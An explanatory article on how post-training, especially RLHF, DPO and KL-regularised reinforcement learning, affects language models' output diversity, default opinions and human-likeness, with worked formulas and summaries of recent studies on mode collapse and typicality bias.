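# Does Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Make Language Models Narrower or More Human-Like?

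## The two stages of training, and what "narrower" and "human-like" can mean

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers build the models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large and varied body of text. In the second, post-training, developers train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is part of post-training. People compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's release and adds that it has since become just one part of post-training.

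Two common claims about this second stage are that it narrows a model and that it makes the model more human-like. These claims don't necessarily conflict, because "narrower" and "human-like" each have several meanings, and a model can change in one sense while staying the same, or changing in the opposite direction, in another.

### What pretraining produces

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training raises the probability of the token that did. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Olmo 3 family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs and other sources.

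Many people wrote that text, and the way training scores predictions preserves their disagreements. Suppose the words "the best pet is a" occur many times, followed by "dog" in 60% of cases and "cat" in 40%. Each time, the model's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. A model that predicts 60/40 has an average penalty of about 0.67. One that gives "dog" 99% and "cat" 1% averages about 1.85, because its penalty is large whenever the next word is "cat". The average penalty is lowest when the model reproduces the proportions in the text, so this scoring does not favour picking a side.

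The result, known as a base model, is therefore a distribution over possible continuations. Sampling from it twice can give two texts that seem to be by different writers. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, describe base models as predictors of arbitrary documents and contrast them with post-trained models, which act towards a goal. They argue that a prompt almost never determines what kind of document it begins, and that a base model leaves this as open as the prompt does.

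This distribution overrepresents people who publish a lot, and developers alter it further by removing duplicates and repeating the text they rate highly. A base model is therefore broad, but it doesn't represent humanity evenly.

### What post-training adds

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers train the model on prompts paired with example answers, and it learns to imitate the answers through the same next-token prediction as before. The resulting model replies to a question, where a base model might carry on with more questions. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, used about 10,000 examples, mostly human-written. Tülu 3, which Ai2 released in 2024, used about a million, and other language models wrote most of them.

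Developers next collect preference data. A rater sees a prompt with two or more answers and marks the better one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually reduce these ratings to a simple choice between answers. Lambert notes that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives shown.

Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model, to give any answer a single score. Reinforcement learning requires a judgement on every new answer the language model writes, far more than raters could supply.

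RLHF in the strict sense then starts with the fine-tuned model, the reward model and a further set of prompts. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. This process then repeats. Because the score only approximates what people want, developers normally subtract a penalty, called the KL penalty, for moving away from the starting model. A larger value of the setting β strengthens the penalty and keeps the model closer to its starting point. The reward and the penalty together determine the distribution that training aims at, which can be written as a short formula.

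Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but needs no separate reward model. It trains the fine-tuned model directly on the preference data, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In the basic version, the model generates no new answers during training.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same training loop as RLHF but replaces the reward model with a program. Ai2's *Tülu 3* (2024), which introduced the method under that name, describes a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right, or whether a text obeys a constraint in the prompt, and gives a reward only if the check passes. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and the trained model gets more such tasks right.

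Lambert's book gives an example of what post-training changes. The prompt is the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, names George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, John McCain's later defeat, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline under a gambling law, a fragment about a convention on plant varieties and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which Ai2 made by post-training the Llama model, answers in two sentences, one naming Bush and the other giving the dates of his two terms.

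Both models have the fact, but the base model continues the prompt as if it were the start of a web page, while the post-trained model answers it as a question. One sample from each can illustrate this difference but not measure it. The comparison is also an awkward illustration of RLHF in particular. Lambert attributes the second answer to "RLHF (and other post-training tools)", but according to Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025), those tools were SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the strict RLHF loop, with its reward model, wasn't used.

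### Three senses of "narrower"

If you ask a model a hundred times about a contested question, such as whether a country should lower its voting age to 16, and get nearly the same paragraph each time, the model is narrow in the sense that its answers to one prompt vary little. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model settles on one or a few kinds of answer even though many would have been acceptable.

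A model is narrow in another sense if its default behaviour, meaning its output when the prompt specifies no perspective or role, favours one viewpoint. Counting distinct phrasings would not detect this, because a hundred answers in quite different words might all favour the change, while that repeated paragraph might still be even-handed.

Steerability is how faithfully a model takes up a perspective on request. One way to test it is to ask the model to argue against its default view as a committed opponent would. If the model does this well, the opposing view was available all along, even though the model didn't offer it by default. If it produces a feeble caricature, it may have lost the ability to produce the alternatives. Losing that ability is the most serious kind of narrowing, since a user cannot prompt around it. It is also the hardest to establish, because a failed prompt shows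 only that one request did not work, and a better one might have.

### Four senses of "human-like"

In the simplest sense, a model is human-like if people like its answers. Preference training optimizes most directly for this approval, which has little to do with whether the answers resemble human writing. People approve of many answers that no person would write, such as an instant, tidy summary of forty pages.

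A model can also be human-like in that it predicts what a person does, which is called behavioural fit. Researchers can test this by giving the model the situation that a participant in an experiment faced and measuring how much probability it puts on the participant's choice.

A model can match the spread of opinion in a population without being good at predicting any one person's view. If 60% of citizens favour a lower voting age and 40% oppose it, a model whose answers split 60/40 matches the spread, even if it does not predict which citizens hold which view. A model that always answers "yes" agrees with the majority but leaves out the 40% who are opposed.

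Finally, a model can seem human to an observer. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) measures this in written text by using GPT-2, an older language model, to compare how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" with how probable it is after "It said". A greeting scores high and computer code scores low. Student annotators largely agreed about which texts sounded human, and their labels correlated with the scores. The measure captures tone, which is not quite the same as passing for a person in a long conversation. The Assistant persona, the character that post-training teaches a model to present, matters for both.

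Cheng and colleagues then applied the measure to more than 400,000 examples, including datasets in which people had chosen between answers. People generally preferred the answer that sounded less human. Participants in a user study complained that pleasantries made answers longer and less informative, and that phrases like "I can imagine that feeling" were misleading from a machine. So training a model to give answers people prefer does not necessarily make it seem more human, and might make it seem less human.

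Poetry shows how post-training can improve a model's writing in one sense and worsen it in another. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had a base model and two post-trained versions of it write four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Human judges compared the poems in pairs, separately for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics and the most pleasant on none. Pleasantness correlated with overall preference (a rank correlation of 0.34), but originality did not (−0.08). The study covered only four topics, and the base model's poem was preferred overall on one of them. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if post-training made a model's writing more likely to win approval but less varied.

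### How researchers measure these things

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For answers with probabilities *p*, it is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p*. Eight equally likely answers have an entropy of 3 bits. If one answer takes 90% and the other seven share the rest equally, entropy falls to about 0.75 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of answers, which is 8 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second, even though all eight answers are still possible. Researchers compute entropy over whole answers or over the next token, and the two can differ because several likely next words may lead to the same conclusion.

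Long answers are almost never identical, so counting distinct answers is useless for essays and stories. Researchers instead measure how similar the answers are in meaning. A separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and the average distance between pairs of answers is the diversity score. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt and computed this score along with a count of distinct word sequences. They also used the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different answers by treating near-duplicates as one. It is 1 if all 16 answers mean the same thing and 16 if they have nothing in common.

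Whether a model looks narrower after post-training can depend on how diversity is measured. On a story-writing task, Olmo 3 Think, the post-trained reasoning version of the Olmo 3 base model, used more varied wording than the base model but told more similar stories. The word-sequence diversity score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Olmo 3 Think, while the semantic diversity score fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

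The usual measure of behavioural fit is the log-likelihood of human choices. Suppose a person made three choices to which a model had given probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The natural logarithms are −0.22, −0.69 and −2.30, which add up to −3.22, and a total closer to zero means a better fit. The choice with a probability of 0.1 lowers the total more than the other two combined. Log-likelihood therefore penalises overconfidence heavily, and a model that has become narrow will tend to score badly even if its most probable answer is also the most common human one. Perplexity applies the same idea to ordinary text. It measures how improbable human-written text is under a model, per token, so lower is better. Li and colleagues use it to test how well models still predict documents.

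Researchers compare a model with a population by computing a distance between their answer distributions. One simple measure is how much probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a model answers 95/5 where the population answers 60/40, the distance is 35 percentage points. Entropy cannot replace this measure, because a model may spread its answers widely without matching the population's distribution.

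A measured distance also depends on what the model is compared with. West and Potts asked models for random whole numbers from 0 to 10, collected 1,500 from each and measured how far the results were from a perfectly even spread. The post-trained models were roughly ten or more times as far from even as their base models, mainly because they kept returning 7. But people asked for a random number also favour 7. The shift is a failure if the goal is an even spread, but it could make a model more human-like until it returns 7 more often than people do. The experiment did not include the human data needed to show where that point lies.

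### Isolating human feedback from the rest

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from comparing a base model with a fully post-trained one. A difference between the two could come from the example answers in SFT, preference training, verifiable rewards or an interaction between them. Karouzos and colleagues point out that earlier studies attributed lost variety to DPO in one kind of task, the reward step in another and SFT in a third, without separating the effect of the training method from that of the training data.

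Some designs isolate the effects of training better. West and Potts tested versions of one base model that had stopped after SFT, after DPO and after the full recipe. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) starts from base versions of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 and does the later training from scratch to see the effect of each stage. Even then, the prompts are seldom identical across models, because post-trained models use special markers around the user's turn and base models do not.

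Some base models, too, have already been trained on instructions. Before calling Olmo 3 a base model, Ettinger and colleagues trained it on a further 100 billion selected tokens, including instructions and worked reasoning added to prepare it for post-training. When developers do this, part of the change happens before the comparison begins, so the measured difference between the base and final models may be too small.

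A larger difficulty concerns the word "human". Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. Human comparisons are expensive, and many projects let another language model do the judging. In the models that researchers can take apart, preference training often looks like this:

| Model | Who or what picked the better answer | Training that followed |
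|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022), for comparison | People | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
| Tülu 2+DPO (2023) | GPT-4 | DPO |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | GPT-4o | DPO, then RL with verifiable rewards |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | A rule: the larger model's answer wins | DPO, then RL with verifiable and model-judged rewards |

The label "RLHF" is now applied to much of this. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) use the heading "RLHF training" for the training of Tülu 2, which consisted of running DPO on a dataset named UltraFeedback. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes that dataset as AI feedback. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt, and *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) confirms that GPT-4 replaced human evaluators, rating more than 255,000 answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness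 and how well they followed instructions. Tülu 2 is one of the "RLHF models" in the study by Li and colleagues. Another is Meta's Llama 2 Chat, for which the developers did collect human preferences, in 14 rounds. Because the study averages over both models, its result describes post-training in a loose sense and cannot isolate what human raters contributed.

An AI judge must pass on some human taste, since it learned from people, but its judgments often differ from theirs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) cites an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between two answers at random. The same study also tried using no judge and always labeling the larger model's answer as the better one. Training on those labels worked about as well as training on labels from GPT-4o, except on one benchmark of open-ended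 chat. The developers of Olmo 3 Think adopted this rule, pairing answers from a model with 32 billion parameters with answers from one with 0.6 billion.

It may therefore matter little for benchmark scores whether humans or AI models judge the responses. It could well matter more for variety and opinions, since a rater's taste and politics can influence these more than mathematics, and comparing benchmark scores does not settle that. We can't find out from the leading commercial models, because the balance of human and AI judgements in their training is not public.

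## How preference judgements reshape a model's distribution

Training on comparisons uses the same mathematics whether people or AI models make them. With the settings developers commonly use, it can make a model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred. The size of this effect depends on how strongly raters favor one answer, how probable each answer was before this training, and how heavily the KL penalty is weighted.

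### From comparisons to scores

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and 60% of raters prefer A. The reward model has to express that preference as a score for each answer. Developers usually link scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. The odds that A wins, meaning its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, are exp(r(A) − r(B)). A 60/40 split means odds of 1.5, so the scores differ by the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. An 80/20 split means odds of 4 and a difference of about 1.39.

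Developers train the reward model with the same penalty as in pretraining, but apply it to raters' choices instead of next tokens. If 60% of raters prefer one response to another, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives that response a 60% chance of being preferred. A well-fitted reward model therefore preserves the disagreement among raters.

A single score per answer does not show why raters disagreed. A 60/40 split may come from two groups with settled and opposite tastes, or from people whose own choices vary from day to day. Disagreement is common. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) lists agreement rates between raters of 68% and 72% in two OpenAI projects. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that raters disagreed 37% of the time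 in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. A single score also cannot represent a cycle, in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### What the training aims at

The reinforcement learning step looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, and π(y) is the probability it gives to a complete answer y to the prompt. The reference model, π_ref, is normally a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from which this step began. The average reward is the average of r(y) over answers that π generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers that π generates, and it is zero when the two models are identical. If π always gave one answer that the reference model gave once in a thousand times, the divergence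 would be ln 1000, or about 6.9. The setting β determines how much reward to subtract for each unit of divergence, so at β = 0.1 that collapse onto one answer would subtract 0.69 units of reward.

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The optimum π* is found by multiplying each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then dividing by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that π* is optimal. For any model π, the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so no model can do better than π*. Training with a KL penalty therefore moves a model towards a definite target distribution.

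For two answers, Z cancels out:

odds of A over B at the optimum = odds under the reference model × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

The notation varies between papers. Some use β for the inverse of the penalty, as physicists do with temperature, so a large β means a weak penalty. Dymetman uses β for the penalty but plots results against λ = 1/β, and others call the penalty τ. Whether "raising β" makes a model more or less varied therefore depends on the paper's convention.

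DPO has the same optimum. It uses β times the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y) as the score and fits that score to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. To represent a score gap of 0.41 between two responses at β = 0.1, the model must therefore shift their log-odds by 4.1 from the reference model's value.

### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

In the example, the score gap is ln 1.5. If the reference model is equally likely to produce A and B, the odds of A over B at the optimum are 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the odds are 1.5, and the model produces A 60% of the time, as often as raters prefer it. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the model produces A about 98% of the time.

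| Share of raters preferring A | Model gives A at β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

Slocum and colleagues state the general result in Proposition 3.1. If a share p of raters prefers an answer y to the alternative, the optimal model gives y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × p^(1/β). They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so p is raised to a power between 10 and 100. With more than two answers, p becomes the share of people who like y best. They imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, their formula gives a higher minimum wage more than 99.99%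 of the probability.

Pretraining preserves a 60/40 split between answers in the text, and the reward model preserves a 60/40 split among raters. The split disappears only in the reinforcement learning step, which rewards the model for giving answers that raters prefer, not for predicting how often they prefer them. An answer that 40% of raters would have chosen then usually earns a lower score than the one the majority prefers.

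In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that maximising reward without a penalty leads a model to give only the majority's answer, however narrow the majority. They propose preference matching instead, where a model gives answers in the same proportions as the preferences the reward model has learned. They require this only for prompts with no single correct answer.

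The row for β = 1 in the table meets that standard, but only because the reference model was neutral. If the reference model had given A a 10% chance and B a 90% chance, the optimum at β = 1 would give A only 14%, well below its support among raters. At β = 0.1, it would give A about 87%. The two answers are equally likely at a β of about 0.18, and below that value the raters' majority outweighs the reference model's bias toward B. A weak penalty can therefore make a formerly rare answer the usual one, which is often what developers want from this training.

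The numbers in the table also depend on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The usual range of β therefore gives only a rough idea of how concentrated a real model's target is. The table casts some doubt on an example from Slocum and colleagues, in which a model trained in this way picks one of two synonyms nearly every time although people hardly care which it uses. If 51% of people prefer one word, this happens at β = 0.01, but at β = 0.1 the model still uses the other word 40% of the time.

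Amplifying the majority view does no harm when the minority is simply wrong. If 80% of raters recognise the correct answer and 20% make a mistake, a model that gives the correct answer 99.9999% of the time does better than one that copies the raters. Slocum and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement in HH-RLHF may be random error, in which case favouring the majority cancels out individual mistakes, as a vote would. But if the 20% hold a different opinion, the same amplification distorts the range of views, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two cases.

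Training amplifies the text that raters prefer, which need not express the majority's opinion. When judging answers on whether to lower the voting age, for example, raters may prefer a paragraph that sets out both sides to one that takes a side. The optimal model would then concentrate its probability on the even-handed paragraph. Its answers would become less varied, but its default behaviour would not tilt towards one viewpoint.

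### Is the objective designed to collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute lost variety to the training objective. They argue that under common settings, even a model whose training succeeded completely would concentrate on one kind of answer, so more computing power and better data would only bring a model closer to that result. Researchers often treat lost variety instead as a failure of training that better exploration or more careful optimisation would fix.

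Their argument compares the probabilities of two answers at the optimum. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the ratio between them grows exponentially with the difference in reward divided by β. With a reward difference of 0.1 and β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, the better answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. With β this small, a good answer is therefore almost eliminated if the reward model scores it even slightly below another.

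The example is correct, but its result depends heavily on its very small β. At β = 0.01, the reward gap is ten times β and multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 22,000, whereas at β = 0.1 the same gap equals β and multiplies them by only 2.7. A gap of five times β would multiply them by about 150. When good answers differ in reward by many times β, the target distribution is narrow, and a perfect optimiser would make the model narrow too.

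GX-Chen and colleagues also consider answers that differ both in reward and in their probability under the reference model. If the rarer of two answers has the higher reward, there is one value of β at which they become equally likely. In one simulation, the more common answer had a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one 1.0, which put the switching point at 0.132 according to the formula. As predicted, the trained model gave more probability to the common answer at β = 0.15 and to the rarer one at β = 0.10. On this account, β mostly determines which answer is more likely. Raising it preserves variety, but also leaves more probability on poor answers.

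The traditional case for the KL penalty is based on the same formula but leads to a more favourable conclusion. Korbak and colleagues compare training with and without the penalty. Without it, the ideal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and the model has explored every possibility. They cite signs of this collapse in translation, summarisation, dialogue and story generation. With the penalty, the optimum has the form of a Bayesian update, in which the reference model supplies the prior, the rewards act as evidence, and the result is a revised distribution instead of a single answer. Korbak and colleagues think this is why training with a penalty can preserve the original model's fluency and diversity.

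*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimal model does too, because multiplying a positive number by an exponential never produces zero. The paper concludes that the model cannot collapse onto one answer or a small set of them.

That conclusion is too strong if "collapse" has its ordinary meaning. In Slocum and colleagues' 80/20 example, the minority answer keeps a probability of one in a million, so a user who asked a hundred times would almost certainly never see it. The guarantee rules out zero probability, but mode collapse as researchers measure it only requires the alternatives to become very rare.

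The penalty also limits how far the whole distribution can move. The reference model has a penalty of zero, so the optimal model must gain at least as much average reward over it as it loses to the penalty. Its KL divergence from the reference model can therefore be at most that gain divided by β. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β = 1, the divergence cannot exceed 1, and the model cannot collapse onto any answer that the reference model gave less than about 37% of the time. At β = 0.1 the limit is 10. Complete collapse onto a one-in-a-thousand answer produces a divergence of only 6.9, so the limit no longer prevents it. The case for the KL penalty is thus strong when β is large relative to the differences in reward, and very weak when β is small.

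This also explains how Slocum and colleagues can blame the KL penalty for lost diversity while Korbak and colleagues credit it with preserving diversity. The penalty pushes a model both towards varied answers and towards answers that are probable under the reference model, and a single setting, β, controls the strength of both. Any penalty preserves more variety than no penalty. But a developer who lowers β to let the model move further from the reference model also weakens the push towards variety.

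The formula gives the distribution of answers to one prompt at a time. A different prompt has a different reference distribution and different rewards, so a collapsed target for "Should the voting age be 16?" doesn't imply that the model has lost the ability to argue the other side when asked. The formula predicts less variety and a more uniform default, but it doesn't determine whether prompts can still steer the model away from that default.

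### When several answers earn the same reward

Ties are common with verifiable rewards because a program typically gives 1 to every correct solution and 0 to every wrong one. Two correct solutions therefore get the same reward, and the formula keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If one correct proof was 15 times as likely as another before training, it is still 15 times as likely at the optimum.

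GX-Chen and colleagues count this as another way the objective specifies a narrow target, since lowering β never raises the rarer solution's probability relative to the more common one's. That is fair if the goal is for every good answer to be likely, but it explains narrowing less well, because the optimum keeps the imbalance it inherited without adding to it. The overall spread still shrinks as wrong answers lose probability, but that loss is rarely a problem. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, treat the same property as a strength of reinforcement learning, since the method they criticise can widen the gap between equally correct answers even at its optimum.

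Dymetman distinguishes between having no penalty and having one that shrinks towards zero. With no penalty, every model that gives only correct answers earns the maximum score, whether it repeats one solution or uses them all. With a shrinking penalty, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed. If the reference model gives three correct answers probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and wrong answers make up the other 50%, the optimum approaches 20%, 44% and 36%.

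In practice, training often produces a narrower distribution than the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2 in a required format, with the same reward for both. They repeated ordinary training at several values of β, and all but one run ended with the model producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum should have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless the base model almost never wrote 2, the collapse must have come largely from the training process.

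Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) offer an explanation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. In a simplified model with one adjustable number per answer, the push each answer receives is its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 10%, and wrong answers take up the rest. The average reward is 0.4, so each correct answer beats the average by 0.6. The first receives a push of 0.18 and the second only 0.06. The more common answer's lead grows, although both are equally correct, and it then receives a still larger share of the next push.

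Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, but their proof covers the objective without a KL penalty. They accept that a penalty counters the pressure toward collapse, but say it needs careful tuning. The pressure also fades as wrong answers disappear, because a correct answer then scores only slightly above the average. In a simulation by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, two separate groups among 100 possible actions earned equal rewards, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm kept both groups at every positive value of β. However, the simulated model could settle at its optimum, and a language model with billions of shared parameters may never do so.

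Dymetman shows why a small β is risky for models that cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly. In an example with three correct answers, one candidate model is right 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers almost ideally. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. When β falls below about 0.06, the second candidate scores higher because its extra accuracy outweighs its larger penalty. The ideal distribution would score higher than both, but a limited model may only be able to represent compromises like these.

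Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that, in practice, developers sometimes omit the explicit penalty and seldom train until a model stops changing. Stopping early keeps the model close to its starting point, somewhat as a penalty would. The formula for the optimum therefore shows the direction of training but is a poor predictor of how varied a particular released model will be.

Exact ties occur mostly when a program checks the answers. A reward model trained on preferences gives almost every answer a slightly different score, so the exponential amplification applies in full to jokes, essays and advice, where many answers would have been acceptable. Those small differences in score may not reflect differences in quality.

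### A taste for familiar text

One possible source of such differences is a preference for the familiar. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer things they have encountered before and to judge easily processed statements as truer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest that raters therefore favour conventional text, which they call typicality bias. If they are right, training with a perfect reward model and optimiser would still narrow a language model, because the bias is in the preference data.

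They represent an answer's familiarity by the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. The reward then becomes

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. (Slocum and colleagues use the letter α for something else, a bonus for spread-out answers.) Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum adds a factor of π_ref(y) to the power α/β. Combined with the π_ref(y) already there, the reference distribution ends up raised to the power 1 + α/β.

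Suppose the reference model gives three equally good answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Without the bias, the optimum would keep these probabilities. If α = β, the exponent is 2, and squaring gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to about 2.3. With a stronger bias or a weaker penalty, the exponent rises and the most familiar answer gets nearly all the probability, even though the others are equally good.

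To look for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how predictable each answer was to two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with an uncertainty of about 0.07. An answer's chance of getting the higher rating was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when it was one standard deviation more predictable than its rival than when it was one standard deviation less predictable. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, the estimates of α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

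Zhang and colleagues also checked how often five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, using 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, compared with 50% by chance. They were lowest, at 52% to 56%, for a dataset of summaries judged by people. For UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 judged, they were 58% to 60%. The pattern therefore also appears with GPT-4's judgements, and it is weak in one dataset judged by people.

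Neither test isolates a preference for familiar text. Two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity, organisation or completeness, and a well-organised answer may be both more helpful and easier to predict. The HelpSteer analysis also does not control for length. The results do show that raters tend to prefer answers to which the base model assigns higher probability. That tendency is enough to sharpen the distribution, though it is less certain that it should be called a "bias".

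The size of the effect is also hard to infer from these estimates. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, but the HelpSteer analysis used the average per token. For an answer of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the total. At β = 0.1, the exponent would then be about 1.06, rather than the 6.7 obtained by using 0.57 directly. The theory also uses the base model as its reference model, whereas RLHF normally starts from a fine-tuned one. The study gives good reason to expect some additional bias towards typical text, but it doesn't establish typicality bias as the main cause of mode collapse.

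### Do model judges learn the same taste?

Language models now supply many of the comparisons, so the bias could compound. Post-training might make a model write more predictably and also prefer predictable writing as a judge, so that its judgements would narrow the next model further. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They took the versions saved after each stage of training, from the base model through SFT and DPO, and had each one write short stories and judge pairs of stories by the other family.

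A base model can't reliably follow an instruction to judge, so the researchers showed each model two stories and a sentence left unfinished just before it named the better one. They recorded the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, repeated every comparison with the stories in the opposite order, and averaged the results. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much a judge's choice depended on predictability after controlling for length.

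The models' writing became more predictable after training, but their judgements of which story was better hardly changed. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by even one percentage point. The study was too small to rule out an increase of up to about 3 points on an average pair, or 5 points on pairs that differed widely in predictability. OLMo-2's judges slightly favoured predictable stories, as did the base model, while Zephyr's slightly favoured less predictable ones.

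Other habits changed more. When asked which story was "more creative", trained judges gave more weight to length, and in both families the order of the stories affected the final judge more than the base model. "Creative" also became an unreliable criterion after training. Both base models nearly always preferred a story to a copy with its words scrambled. Every trained judge failed this check, and Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time, but all of them passed when asked which story was "better".

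These results weaken the idea of a feedback loop, at least for small models judging fiction. They leave open whether human raters have a typicality bias, since the main experiment involved no human judges. The two stories in each pair also always came from different stages of training, a flaw that Nik Khah and Bahreini could not remove. A judge that liked later-stage writing for its quality would therefore look the same as one that liked it for being predictable.

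Two researchers tried to build cleaner pairs of stories from a single model. Sampling more randomly made the stories less predictable but also damaged some of them. In one, a river on a map has not existed for centuries and is later said to have been erased. The researchers rated eight pairs without knowing how each story had been made, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic. Only one of the others scored as low, and it read fluently but seemed to miss its prompt. Eight pairs and two raters prove little, but they illustrate how raters who only want a coherent story can appear to have a typicality bias, a preference for familiar text.

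## How much variety is lost, and at which stage

In 2022 a widely read online post reported that text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, kept giving the same answers to questions that allow many. When users asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97. The post's title wrongly attributed this to RLHF, and hardly anyone questioned that for months, before it emerged that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF.

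OpenAI had trained the model with supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on answers from earlier models that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. People's judgements shaped the model only by selecting examples for it to imitate. However, OpenAI did not say how it had trained the earlier models. If RLHF-trained models wrote some of the top-rated answers, the fine-tuning may have copied a narrowness that RLHF had produced. Most later research has the same ambiguity, because developers now often take their example answers from other post-trained models.

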